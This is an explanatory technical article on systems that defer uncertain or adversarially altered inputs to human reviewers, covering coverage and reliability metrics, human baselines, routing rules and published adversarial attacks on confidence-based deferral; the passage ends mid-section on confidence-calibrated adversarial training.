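# Deferring uncertain or attacked inputs to people: evaluating the reliability of hybrid human-machine systems

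## How a system that defers to people works

A hybrid human-machine decision system uses a machine-learning model to decide most inputs and people to decide the rest. An online forum can use a model to check most messages for hate speech, with moderators reading those for which its predictions are uncertain. A hospital can use such a system for chest X-rays, with radiologists reading the images that the model handles badly. These systems are used because an ordinary model returns a prediction for every input, however likely that prediction is to be wrong, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes in its opening. Deferral means sending an input to a person instead of acting on the model's prediction.

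The reliability of such a system depends on the model, the rule that decides which inputs go to people, and how well those people judge them, so testing the model alone is not enough. An adversary who builds inputs to deceive the system can target the rule and the people as well as the model.

### One message, from arrival to decision

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hybrid systems, uses content moderation as its running example and reduces it to a choice between two labels, "flag" and "leave up". When someone posts a message on the forum, the model gives each label a probability, say 0.29 for "flag" and 0.71 for "leave up" (invented figures). It predicts the label with the higher probability, in this case "leave up".

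The system now needs a routing score, the number that determines whether the model or a person decides. The simplest choice is the model's confidence in its own prediction, here 0.71. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this confidence as the largest output of the network's last layer. They noted that the score need not be a true probability, as long as the model is wrong less often on inputs with higher scores.

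The forum's operators have set a threshold of 0.90. The message's score of 0.71 is below the threshold, so the message goes to a moderator, who reads it and decides, and the forum acts on that decision. If the score had been 0.95, the message would have stayed up without a moderator seeing it. An input that the system acts on without human review is called an accepted input.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, describe a deferring system as three functions (f, g, h), where f is the model, g is the routing policy and h is the human. The system uses the model's answer when g(x) = 0 and the human's when g(x) = 1. Most methods obtain g by comparing a score with a threshold, as the forum does. Palomba and colleagues reverse the scale so that a high score means "defer", so readers need to check which way the scale runs in each paper.

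Operators can set the threshold by sorting the scores of a validation set, a sample of past inputs, and choosing the cutoff that leaves the desired share to the model. A forum whose staff can read 200 of every 1,000 messages would set the threshold so that 80% of its validation messages score above it. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, express the same staffing limit as a constraint that the probability of deferral must not exceed a fixed number β. Either way, the limit holds for inputs that resemble the sample. If the messages change, the share that reaches the moderators changes too, because the threshold stays fixed.

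In a system that defers, either the model or a person decides each input. In a "second opinion" system, a person decides every case after seeing the model's prediction. Mozannar and colleagues prefer deferral partly because earlier studies found that people given such advice rely on it too much when it is wrong.

### Abstention and deferral

Abstention, or rejection, means that the model withholds a prediction. In the formal definitions, it outputs a special symbol or the words "don't know" instead. The term does not cover what happens to the input afterwards. In deferral, a person gives the answer, which can be wrong.

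Abstention is the older idea. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the system that would read printed characters, some of them degraded by bad printing, with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. He returned to the subject in 1970. According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener later introduced the name "selective classification" for prediction with an option to reject, and Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the approach to deep neural networks. People play no active part in this line of work, and researchers measure the answers the model gives when it does not abstain.

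In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) took account of the person who receives the cases a model declines, an approach they called "learning to defer". They observed that somebody often still has to decide those cases. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor who receives the non-pigmented cases is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain guess. A designer who considered only the model would miss this and have it defer every such case.

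Madras and colleagues also proved how learning to reject relates to learning to defer. A model trained to reject is penalized by a fixed amount for every input it passes on, while a model trained to defer is penalized by the human decision-maker's loss on that input. The two objectives coincide when the human's loss is the same on every input, as it would be for a person who never errs. Anyone who evaluates a deferring system as if it merely abstained is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that reviewers do equally well on every input. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), dropped that assumption and used samples of the expert's actual decisions to learn when to defer.

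### Coverage, selective risk and system reliability

Coverage, c, is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and the review share is the remainder, 1 − c. Selective risk is the model's error rate on accepted inputs, or 1 − a, where a is its accuracy on those inputs. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) still defines coverage and risk in the same form as Geifman and El-Yaniv did in 2017.

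A confident error is a wrong prediction on an accepted input, so no reviewer sees it. Confident errors make up a share c·(1 − a) of all inputs. This share is smaller than the selective risk, 1 − a, whenever the system defers anything, so reporting one number as the other will mislead readers.

Raising the threshold usually lowers both selective risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that classified 93.54% of the validation images correctly when it had to answer every time. With a target of at most 5% errors among accepted images, the system accepted 95.96% of the test images and got 4.86% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it accepted 78.56% and got 0.92% wrong. For an abstaining classifier, this is the whole result, but in a deferring system somebody has to label the other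 21.44% of the images, and these figures don't include the errors made on them.

System reliability, written R, counts them too. It is the share of all inputs, accepted and deferred, that end in a correct decision:

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Here h is reviewer accuracy, the share of deferred inputs that the review process decides correctly. The identity needs no assumption about the model or the people, because every input is either accepted or deferred. The outcome is right if the model is right on an accepted input or the reviewer is right on a deferred one. Palomba and colleagues write the identity for a single input, and averaging over all inputs gives R. Mozannar and colleagues minimise the "system error", which is 1 − R.

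Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forum receives 1,000 messages, and the model keeps 800 and defers 200 to the moderators. The model is right on 98% of the messages it keeps, and the moderators are right on 90% of theirs.

| | Messages | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 784 | 16 |
| Deferred | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 964 | 36 |

So R = 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.964. Selective risk is 2%, and confident errors are 1.6% of all messages. The moderators reviewed a fifth of the messages but made more than half of the errors. If the model made no errors on its 800 messages, R would rise only to 0.98, because the moderators' 20 errors would remain.

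The gain from deferral depends on how accurate the model would have been on the 200 messages it deferred. If it would have been right on 140 of them, or 70%, the model alone would have scored 0.924, and deferral added 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.04. In general, the gain is the review share multiplied by the difference between the reviewers' accuracy and the model's accuracy on the deferred inputs. In the melanoma case the difference is negative, so deferral lowers accuracy. Palomba and colleagues base their evaluation method on this difference, which they treat as the causal effect of deferring. The difference is easy to compute if the operator keeps the model's unused predictions on deferred inputs, and hard to recover otherwise.

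The identity is easy to misuse because c, a and h do not change independently. The term h is the reviewers' accuracy on the inputs that this routing rule sends them, not their general accuracy. A higher threshold lowers c, usually raises a, and changes the mix of inputs that reviewers receive, so h changes too. We therefore can't expect the right answer from the formula if we use a new value of c with the old a and h.

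Measuring h also requires a correct answer that does not come from the reviewer. In Mozannar and colleagues' chest X-ray example, the true label could come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the human prediction from a single radiologist who took no part in the consensus. If an operator records the moderator's decision as the truth, h equals 1 by construction. In the forum example, that would change 0.964 to 0.984 even though every decision stayed the same.

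### Inputs built to deceive the model

An adversarial input, unlike the inputs discussed so far, is one that someone has constructed or altered to make the model get it wrong. The United States standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term "evasion attack" for altering inputs to a model already in use. Well-known cases include stop signs altered so that vision models classified them as speed limit signs.

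An attacker can change many pixels in a photograph of a bird by amounts too small to notice, so that a model that has to choose between "bird" and "bicycle" outputs "bicycle" with high confidence. Similarly, a user can replace a few letters in a threatening message with look-alike characters from another alphabet. Readers see the same threat, but the forum's model, which would have flagged the original message, now predicts "leave up" with a confidence of 0.96 (an invented figure). This is above the threshold of 0.90, so the message stays on the forum without a moderator reading it.

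In a system that defers, the routing score comes from the same model that the attacker is manipulating, so a change that flips the prediction can also raise the score. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) notes that models often report high confidence on blatant errors, so trusting a model only when it is certain does not by itself protect against them. The guarantees of selective classification do not help either. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method keeps selective risk below a target with a stated probability, but only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold, and an attacker has no reason to choose inputs from that distribution.

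Both examples begin with a known input and change it a little. Researchers usually formalise this as a small perturbation, in which the altered input x′ must lie within a fixed distance γ of the original x, or ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ. This restriction is convenient because x′ then has the same correct label as x, so nobody has to check it again. Real attackers are under no such restriction. Someone who wants a bird misclassified can rotate the photograph, or try other photographs of birds until one fails. Someone making a threat can write a new one in heavy irony. Inputs that need no particular starting point are called unrestricted. Brown and colleagues noted that a defence against small changes to every pixel gives no protection against a small rotation. Justin Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that people cannot perceive, and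 reported in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that they found no compelling example. An evaluation that covers only small perturbations therefore leaves out much of what an attacker can do.

Unrestricted inputs can be made from scratch, in which case they inherit no label and someone has to decide the right answer. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest on the bird-or-bicycle task in which human judges labeled the images, and an attack counted only if the judges agreed unanimously on the label. Models could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and had to get 80% of a set of ordinary images right. They could abstain on any number of adversarial images, but a single confident error on one of these defeated them.

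These contest rules measure confident errors strictly. They don't penalize abstention under attack, which is reasonable for a contest without human reviewers. A model that abstained on every adversarial image would win, but in a deferring system it would send all of those images to a person.

### What the attacker is after

An attacker can therefore try to cause a confident error, which is a wrong prediction that clears the threshold and takes effect with no person involved, or to overload the review queue with inputs that make the model unsure. The second kind of attack is called a forced deferral, and it can succeed even if the model never makes a confident error.

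The two aims correspond to established categories in computer security. NIST distinguishes an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes a model produce the outputs the attacker wants, from an availability breakdown, in which the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a service. A flooded review queue fits the second definition, although NIST's examples are attacks on the model and its training data. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on the routing step. It shows that they can misdirect inputs or overwhelm the decision-makers who receive them, and that existing methods, typically designed for clean data, are highly vulnerable.

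In the identity, a confident error lowers a. Forced deferral lowers c, and may also lower h if reviewers start to hurry. In either case, the drop in R depends on the attack share, the fraction of incoming inputs that an adversary has constructed or altered.

Defending against one of the attacker's aims can make the other easier to achieve. If the forum raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 to catch more disguised threats, more ordinary messages also go to the moderators, and an attacker needs fewer messages to swamp them. Suppose instead that the threshold stays the same and an attacker adds 300 ambiguous messages to the usual 1,000. The moderators, who have time for 200, now face 500. They can let 300 wait, or read all 500 and spend less than half the usual time on each. The operators can also lower the threshold until the queue is manageable, but then some messages that would have gone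 to a moderator stay up without review.

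## What "human-level reliability" can mean

Suppose the forum's operators claim that their system is as reliable as a human. Its reliability in the worked example was R = 0.964, but checking the claim also requires the human baseline, B, which is the accuracy of people who decide the same inputs without the model. B differs from h, which covers only deferred inputs.

B varies with the people and with the inputs, so whoever makes the claim has to say which people and which inputs they mean. They also have to say which errors count and at what cost, and how far the system may fall below B and still count as equal. That allowance is the margin, m. Only then does the claim become an inequality that someone can test:

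R ≥ B − m

A system that faces attackers needs two such inequalities, one for ordinary inputs and one for attacked inputs:

R_ord ≥ B_ord − m_ord

R_att ≥ B_att − m_att

A single average over all traffic can hide a failure. Suppose 1% of the forum's messages come from attackers, and the system is right on 97% of ordinary messages but only 30% of attacked ones. People would be right on 96% of ordinary messages and 95% of attacked ones (these figures are invented). Overall, the system scores 96.3% and people score 96.0%, so the system looks slightly better than human even though seven in ten attacks succeed. The attacker also decides how many attacks to send, and if their share rises to 5%, the system drops to about 94% while people stay at about 96%.

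### Which people and which inputs

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, "human-level" can mean an accuracy of only about 82%. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared three sets of labels from crowd workers with 13 classifiers trained on the same kind of labels. The workers were right on 81.9% to 82.8% of the images and the classifiers on 84.5% to 90.0%, so every classifier is superhuman by this standard. But the workers did better than the classifiers on images where the classifiers had low confidence, which are the images a deferring system would send to people.

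A panel is a higher standard than one person. If three moderators are each right on 90% of messages and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right on 97.2%. The forum's system, at 96.4%, would then be more reliable than one moderator but less reliable than the panel. People tend to get some of the same messages wrong, so a real panel improves on a single moderator by less than this.

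Anyone who publishes a human score should therefore say who the people were. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to benchmarks that report the human score and explain how it was obtained, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires reports of an "expert" baseline to state the participants' field and their education or experience. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that claims of superhuman performance in language understanding lacked adequate grounds. It recommended training annotators properly, paying them more to motivate them, and publishing each person's answers so others can calculate the best and worst scores.

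For the forum, the natural human baseline is the moderators who would do the work without a model, under their usual time limits. The time limits can change the result. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which images built to fool ordinary classifiers also fooled people, but only when they had little time to look.

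Without an attack, the choice of inputs affects people's accuracy less than models'. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNetV2 is a later replication of its test set. According to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), people score about the same on both. Under attack, human accuracy depends on what the attacker does. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which six people looked at photographs from ten distinct ImageNet classes, overlaid with geometric masks that had fooled some models especially often. They averaged more than 93% correct at every difficulty level. Bartoldson and colleagues used a different attack and found much lower human accuracy.

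### Which errors count and what margin is acceptable

Accuracy treats every error as equally bad, which a forum's operators would probably not accept. As an invented example, suppose a missed threat does ten times as much harm as a wrongly flagged message. Suppose also that moderators working alone would make 40 errors in 1,000 messages and the hybrid system makes 36, split as follows.

| | Missed threats | Wrongly flagged | Errors | Cost |
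|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators alone | 10 | 30 | 40 | 130 |
| Hybrid system | 20 | 16 | 36 | 216 |

The system makes fewer errors than the moderators but does more harm. Operators who care about the difference can write the inequality in terms of harm, so that the harm the system does must not exceed the moderators' by more than a margin.

Some recorded errors should perhaps not count. ImageNet has categories that overlap or contain one another, so a model can be marked wrong for an answer that is also correct. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used expert labelers and merged such categories to isolate the real mistakes.

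A margin that looks small next to the accuracy can be large next to the error rate. If B is 0.96 and m is 0.02, the system passes at 0.94, with 60 errors per 1,000 messages where people would make 40. The margin also has to be wide enough for the available data to support the claim. In the table, the system is ahead of the moderators by 0.4 percentage points. If each score comes from a separate sample of 1,000 messages, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about ±1.7 points, so the system could be 1.3 points worse. The data would support a margin of two points but not one. Operators should choose the margin before they see the results, so that they can't pick one because their system passes it.

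### What people see in attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why no model gets close to 100% on the standard test of robustness for CIFAR-10. The test uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that can change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, meaning that it still classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack.

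Three members of the research team then labeled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the model. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, with no time limit, and marked each answer as low or high confidence. Afterwards they labeled the unaltered originals. Their average accuracy was about a quarter lower on the altered images than on the originals, and the published figures imply that they got roughly 64% of the altered ones right.

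From this, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would score 90.46% on the full set of 10,000 attacked images. The estimate assumes, without testing, that people would get all the other 7,371 images right. If people were right on 97% of those images (an invented figure), the estimate would fall to 88.2%. The attack also searched for changes that would fool the model, not people. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the numbers do not measure how well people would do if someone attacked them directly.

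Three researchers who already knew the dataset are also a small and unusual sample. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human studies of adversarial images, calls for large samples of reliable and unbiased human data. The crowd workers in Liu and colleagues' comparison scored about 82% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, lower than the researchers' estimated score on attacked ones, so the choice of people can evidently affect scores on this dataset as much as the attack does.

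The study also found that many of the altered images no longer showed what their labels said. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of four judges (three people and the AI model GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer because the attack had in effect drawn a different object, such as a dog in a picture labeled "horse". The rest showed no clear object. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives informal support from another dataset. A lecture audience saw images altered within the same limit and, choosing from a short list of classes, picked the one the attacker had aimed for.

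Invalid images make 100% accuracy the wrong target. To reach it, a model would have to answer "horse" for an image any person would call a dog. An observer who correctly named everything visible would be marked wrong on most of the 727 invalid images and score around 93%. Measuring a system against 100% therefore overstates how far it is from human performance.

Removing the invalid images still leaves a gap of about 17 percentage points between people and the model. On the 9,273 images that remain, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

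Whether an evaluator should remove such images depends on what the label records. If it records what people see, the correct label for an altered image that everyone sees as a dog is "dog". Likewise, a threat so garbled that no reader recognizes it no longer works as a threat, and leaving it up does the forum little harm. But if the label records a fact about the world, altering the input doesn't change the correct label. If someone alters an X-ray to hide a tumour, the patient still has the tumour, and "healthy" is an error even if every radiologist agrees on it.

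The best robust accuracy has barely moved since that study. *MeanSparse* (2024) added a processing step to Bartoldson and colleagues' model and raised its score from 73.71% to 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 models on the test's public leaderboard and found that 75.28% was still the highest score. This is about 15 points below the estimate for people. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that closing the gap by scaling up existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

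Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The leading robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model without training for robustness. Switching to the robust model therefore makes the inequality for attacked inputs easier to meet and the one for ordinary inputs harder.

### Robust accuracy and human-like judgement

Even a model that matched people on this test might not judge images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. They took two of four classifiers at a time and adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier was confident that the picture showed, say, a lion and the other that it showed a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two categories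 without a time limit, and ten of them judged each picture.

Reznik and colleagues also ran the pictures through 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. These agreed with people's choices between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Because people also disagree with each other, the fair comparison is how well other people's answers predict a person's choice. The majority of the other nine judges matched that choice 85.9% of the time, and the majority of all ten, including the person in question, matched it 88.1% of the time. All 17 classifiers scored well below both figures. On average, two people agreed on 81.3% of pictures, while a classifier and a person agreed on 67.3%.

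The four classifiers that the pictures targeted agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average has to be 50%, because each picture sets two classifiers against each other and every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. But the narrow range shows that none of the four stood out. Reznik and colleagues also simulated human choices that followed one classifier's probabilities, and that classifier agreed with 85.5% to 87.9% of them. None of the four came near this with real people, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

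The explanation is that robust accuracy measures whether a model's answer stays correct when someone changes a natural photograph by a tiny amount, in this case at most 4 on the 255-point scale. Training for robust accuracy fixes the model's behaviour in a small region around each photograph. It doesn't directly teach the model where "lion" should end and "golden retriever" should begin in the space between photographs. The generated pictures come from that space, and people still sort most of them consistently.

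High robust accuracy therefore cannot replace R_att as a measure when attackers can submit unrestricted inputs. Among the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement with people and accuracy, either on unaltered images or under attack. A moderate correlation could have gone undetected with so few classifiers, but we have no reason from these results to expect that classifiers will judge more like people as they score higher on the robustness leaderboard.

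### When people's answers define the truth

The pictures in Reznik and colleagues' study have no correct label apart from what people say, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy. Many ordinary benchmarks have the same limitation, though less obviously, because their "correct" labels are human answers recorded earlier.

Treating human labels as the truth makes it hard to show that a system is better than people. Suppose a moderator is right on 95% of messages and a model on 98%, and they never err on the same message. With two possible labels, they disagree on 7% of messages. If the moderator's answers serve as the truth, the moderator scores 100% and the more accurate model scores 93%. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, point out that this practice assumes people are better than any model trained on their labels. They instead treat the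 true label as unobserved and estimate the accuracy of both people and models from imperfect human answers.

Errors in the labels can also inflate a model's score. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), in nearly a third of ImageNet photographs with several objects, the official label does not name the object that people consider the main one. For some categories, models give the official label anyway, so they score well by learning a quirk of the labeling. In other cases the model is right and the label is wrong. When annotators in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) saw a model's prediction beside the original label, they preferred the prediction on average.

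The human score of 96.46% on valid images is partly circular. Bartoldson and colleagues removed images that their judges had failed to recognize and then scored the same judges on the rest, which was bound to raise the score. A second group of judges would have given a less biased estimate.

Evaluators should use a source of truth other than the judges when one exists. For example, a biopsy can settle what an X-ray showed, and a forum can write its own test threats and label them as such. When no such source exists, one response to the circularity is to keep only the inputs on which a panel is unanimous, as Brown and colleagues did in the bird-or-bicycle contest. A system's errors on these inputs are hard to attribute to ambiguity.

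Unanimity only partly solves the problem. The panel scores 100% on its own unanimous inputs by construction, so B has to come from different people. A panel can also be unanimously wrong, and an attack that draws a convincing dog over a horse makes this more likely. The rule also discards the hardest, most ambiguous inputs, including many that a model would defer. If each member of a panel is independently right on 95% of messages, three members will be unanimous on about 86% and ten members on about 60%. A claim based on unanimous inputs should therefore come with the share of inputs that the rule excluded.

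Operators can still test the system on the disputed messages without deciding who is right. They can measure how often one moderator agrees with the majority of the others, as Reznik and colleagues did with their pictures, and then how often the system agrees with that same majority. If the system's agreement rate is lower by more than the margin, it has not matched an individual moderator on those messages.

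## Choosing which inputs go to a person

Which messages reach the moderators largely determines whether the forum's system can meet both inequalities. In the worked example, the rule compares the model's highest class probability with a threshold of 0.90. Other rules use disagreement between several models, a separate detector of attacked inputs, a proof that small changes cannot alter the prediction, or a second model trained to choose between the classifier and the person. Each needs different information, and most work much worse once an attacker knows about them.

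### A threshold on the highest class probability

This rule needs only the model and a threshold. The standard way to choose the threshold is Chow's rule, which follows from comparing two expected losses.

Suppose a correct prediction costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs d on every input. Let p_k(x) be the probability that k is the correct label for input x. Predicting k then has an expected cost of 1 − p_k(x), which is lowest for the most probable label. If p(x) is the probability of that label, the best prediction costs 1 − p(x) on average, and abstaining is cheaper when

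d < 1 − p(x), or equivalently p(x) < 1 − d

Applying this rule to every input gives the lowest possible total expected cost, because the decision on one input doesn't affect the cost of any other. The forum's threshold of 0.90 corresponds to d = 0.1, meaning its operators would accept ten reviews to avoid one error. With two labels, p(x) is never below 0.5, so a system with d above 0.5 would never abstain.

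A single threshold is no longer optimal when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose again that a missed threat does ten times as much harm as a wrongly flagged message, and let q be the probability that a message is a threat. The expected loss is 10q for leaving the message up, 1 − q for flagging it, and still 0.1 for a review. The system should leave the message up if q is below 0.01, flag it if q is above 0.9, and send it to a moderator in between. A message that the model labels "leave up" with a confidence of 0.95 now goes to a moderator, while one that it labels "flag" with the same confidence is flagged without review.

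The derivation assumes that p(x) is the true probability, but a network only estimates it. If the forum's model is right on only 85% of the messages to which it gives a confidence of 0.95, it accepts them at an expected loss of 0.15 each, compared with 0.1 for a review. Operators can correct for this by checking the model's confidence against its accuracy on past messages, as long as new messages resemble the old ones.

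### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Averaging their probabilities gives a routing score that falls when they disagree. If three networks give "leave up" probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.45 (invented figures), the average is 0.79 and the message goes to a moderator, although either of the first two networks alone would have left it up.

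An ensemble requires the operator to train several networks and run all of them on every input. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. Both methods miss errors that the networks or runs share. For example, networks trained on the same messages may all misread the same look-alike characters and agree on a wrong answer.

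### Detectors and certificates

A detector estimates whether someone has tampered with an input, and the system defers the inputs that look suspicious. Some detectors learn from examples of attacks. Others check whether the network's internal activations on an input resemble its activations on ordinary inputs. A detector does not estimate whether the prediction is right, so the system still needs another rule for untampered inputs that are hard to classify. Detectors have also often failed under attack. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) found that two detectors missed many attacked images even though the attacks did not target the detectors.

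A certificate is a proof that no change to the input smaller than a stated size alters the prediction. In a simple version, suppose that moving the input by a distance t changes each class score by at most L·t, and that the top score leads the next by g. A change of size γ can lower the top score and raise another by at most Lγ each, so the prediction cannot change if g > 2Lγ. The system accepts inputs that pass this test and defers the others to a person.

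This test prevents an attacker who is limited to changes of at most γ from turning a correct prediction into a confident error. Suppose the attacker starts from a message x that the model classifies correctly and changes it to x′, at a distance of at most γ, without changing its correct label. If x′ passes the test, every input within γ of x′, including x, gets the same prediction as x′. The prediction on x′ is therefore correct too.

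But a certificate only shows that a prediction is stable. If the model is wrong on x, it can also be wrong on x′ with a valid certificate. The proof also doesn't cover larger changes or messages written from scratch. And an attacker can still force a deferral, because x′ may fail the test even when x passes. To guarantee that every such x′ passes, the lead at x would have to exceed 4Lγ, twice what x needs to pass.

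### Learned deferral

Chow's rule charges the same amount for every review, although reviewers err more often on some inputs than on others. Let h(x) be the probability that the reviewer decides input x correctly. The expected error is 1 − p(x) if the model decides and 1 − h(x) if the person does, so the system should defer when

h(x) > p(x)

This is the learning-to-defer rule. It reduces to Chow's rule if h(x) equals 1 − d on every input. Mozannar and colleagues also allow a penalty for using the reviewer's time. With the penalty, the rule defers an input only if the reviewer's advantage, h(x) − p(x), exceeds it.

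The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the forum receives 100 messages full of gaming slang, which its moderators understand poorly, and 100 ironic messages, which they understand very well.

| | Model right | Moderator right | Chow's rule, threshold 0.90 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slang | 80% | 70% | Moderator decides | Model decides |
| Irony | 93% | 99% | Model decides | Moderator decides |

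Chow's rule gets 70 + 93 = 163 messages right and learning to defer gets 80 + 99 = 179, each with 100 reviews. Changing the threshold in Chow's rule can't match learning to defer, because any threshold high enough to defer the ironic messages also defers the slang. The moderators then read all 200 messages and get 169 right.

The improvement depends on knowing h(x), which requires past inputs with both the correct answer and a person's own decision. Mozannar and colleagues note that such data is expensive to collect. The reviewer may also have information that the model lacks, such as a user's earlier posts, but the training data records only the resulting decision.

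The simplest way to learn a deferral rule is to train the classifier first, then train a second model to predict when the person will err. Mozannar and colleagues object that the classifier can't adapt to the person this way. If moderators never misjudge irony, a classifier trained together with the deferral rule can leave ironic posts to them and specialize in the rest.

Joint training is hard, though. Mozannar and colleagues studied a case in which the classifier and the deferral rule each divide the inputs with a single flat boundary, and some pair of boundaries makes no errors. They proved that no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not. For moderately sized problems they offer an exact but slow method, and for larger ones a training loss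 that approximates the system's error.

Learned deferral fails when its estimate of h(x) is out of date, for example because the forum has hired new moderators or given its moderators less time. The deferral rule is usually a neural network too, so an attacker can target it in the same way as the classifier.

### How an attacker reverses the ranking

On ordinary inputs, a network makes most of its errors close to the boundary between two classes, where its highest probability is low, so confidence separates right from wrong predictions fairly well. Nothing in the network guarantees this for altered inputs. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the confidence can raise or lower it as easily as they can change the predicted label.

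Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack that changes a model's confidence but not its predictions, so its accuracy stays the same. The attacker calculates which small change to the image would raise the model's confidence in its current prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the attacker moves the image in that direction, and if it is right, in the opposite direction, towards the decision boundary. If the predicted label changes, the attacker halves the step and tries again.

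They tested the attack on ImageNet with EfficientNetB0, a network that classified 77.67% of the images correctly. Selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 0.069 without the attack to 0.553 with it. The worst possible value for a network with this accuracy is about 0.558, which it would reach if it were more confident in every error than in any correct prediction. The attack therefore reversed the confidence ranking almost completely. A user who kept only the most confident 20% of predictions would have got almost nothing but errors. The attack changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the limit in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier.

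An attack of this kind can make the hybrid system less accurate than the model alone. In the worked example, the model would be wrong on 76 of the forum's 1,000 messages if it decided them all, and the threshold sends 60 of those 76 to the moderators. Suppose an attacker could alter every message, and moved those 60 above the threshold and 60 that the model had right below it. The model would still keep 800 messages but get only 724 right. If the moderators were still right on 90% of their 200, they would get 180 right. R would fall from 0.964 to 0.904, below the model's 0.924 alone. The model's accuracy over all 1,000 messages would stay at 0.924, so an operator who monitored only that figure would see no change.

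Ensembles reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked networks they had no direct access to by calculating the input changes on other networks of the same design. Average selective risk rose from 0.070 to 0.437 for a single ResNet50 network, and from 0.064 to 0.279 for an ensemble of five. They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which predictions to accept. Its selective risk on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.67% to 8.29% at the same coverage. Attacking SelectiveNet's class probabilities did more damage in that test than attacking its acceptance output directly.

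The attack's one demanding requirement is that the attacker must know which predictions are wrong, or have another model good enough to guess. This is less of an obstacle for someone posting a threat on the forum, who knows the correct label of their own message, than for someone attacking other people's inputs on a large scale.

### Training confidence to fall under attack

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to label altered images correctly and with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues argued that high confidence is unjustified for images even further from the original. They trained networks to be less confident the further an image is from the data, so that a confidence threshold could reject attacked images.

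Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images. For the other half, the method searches for the small change that makes the network most confident in a wrong label. It then trains the network on a blend of the correct label and a uniform distribution over all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − s)^10

Here s is the size of the change as a fraction of the maximum allowed. An unaltered image has s = 0 and keeps its full label. At a tenth of the maximum, λ is about 0.35. At half the maximum, λ is about 0.001, so the target is almost uniform.

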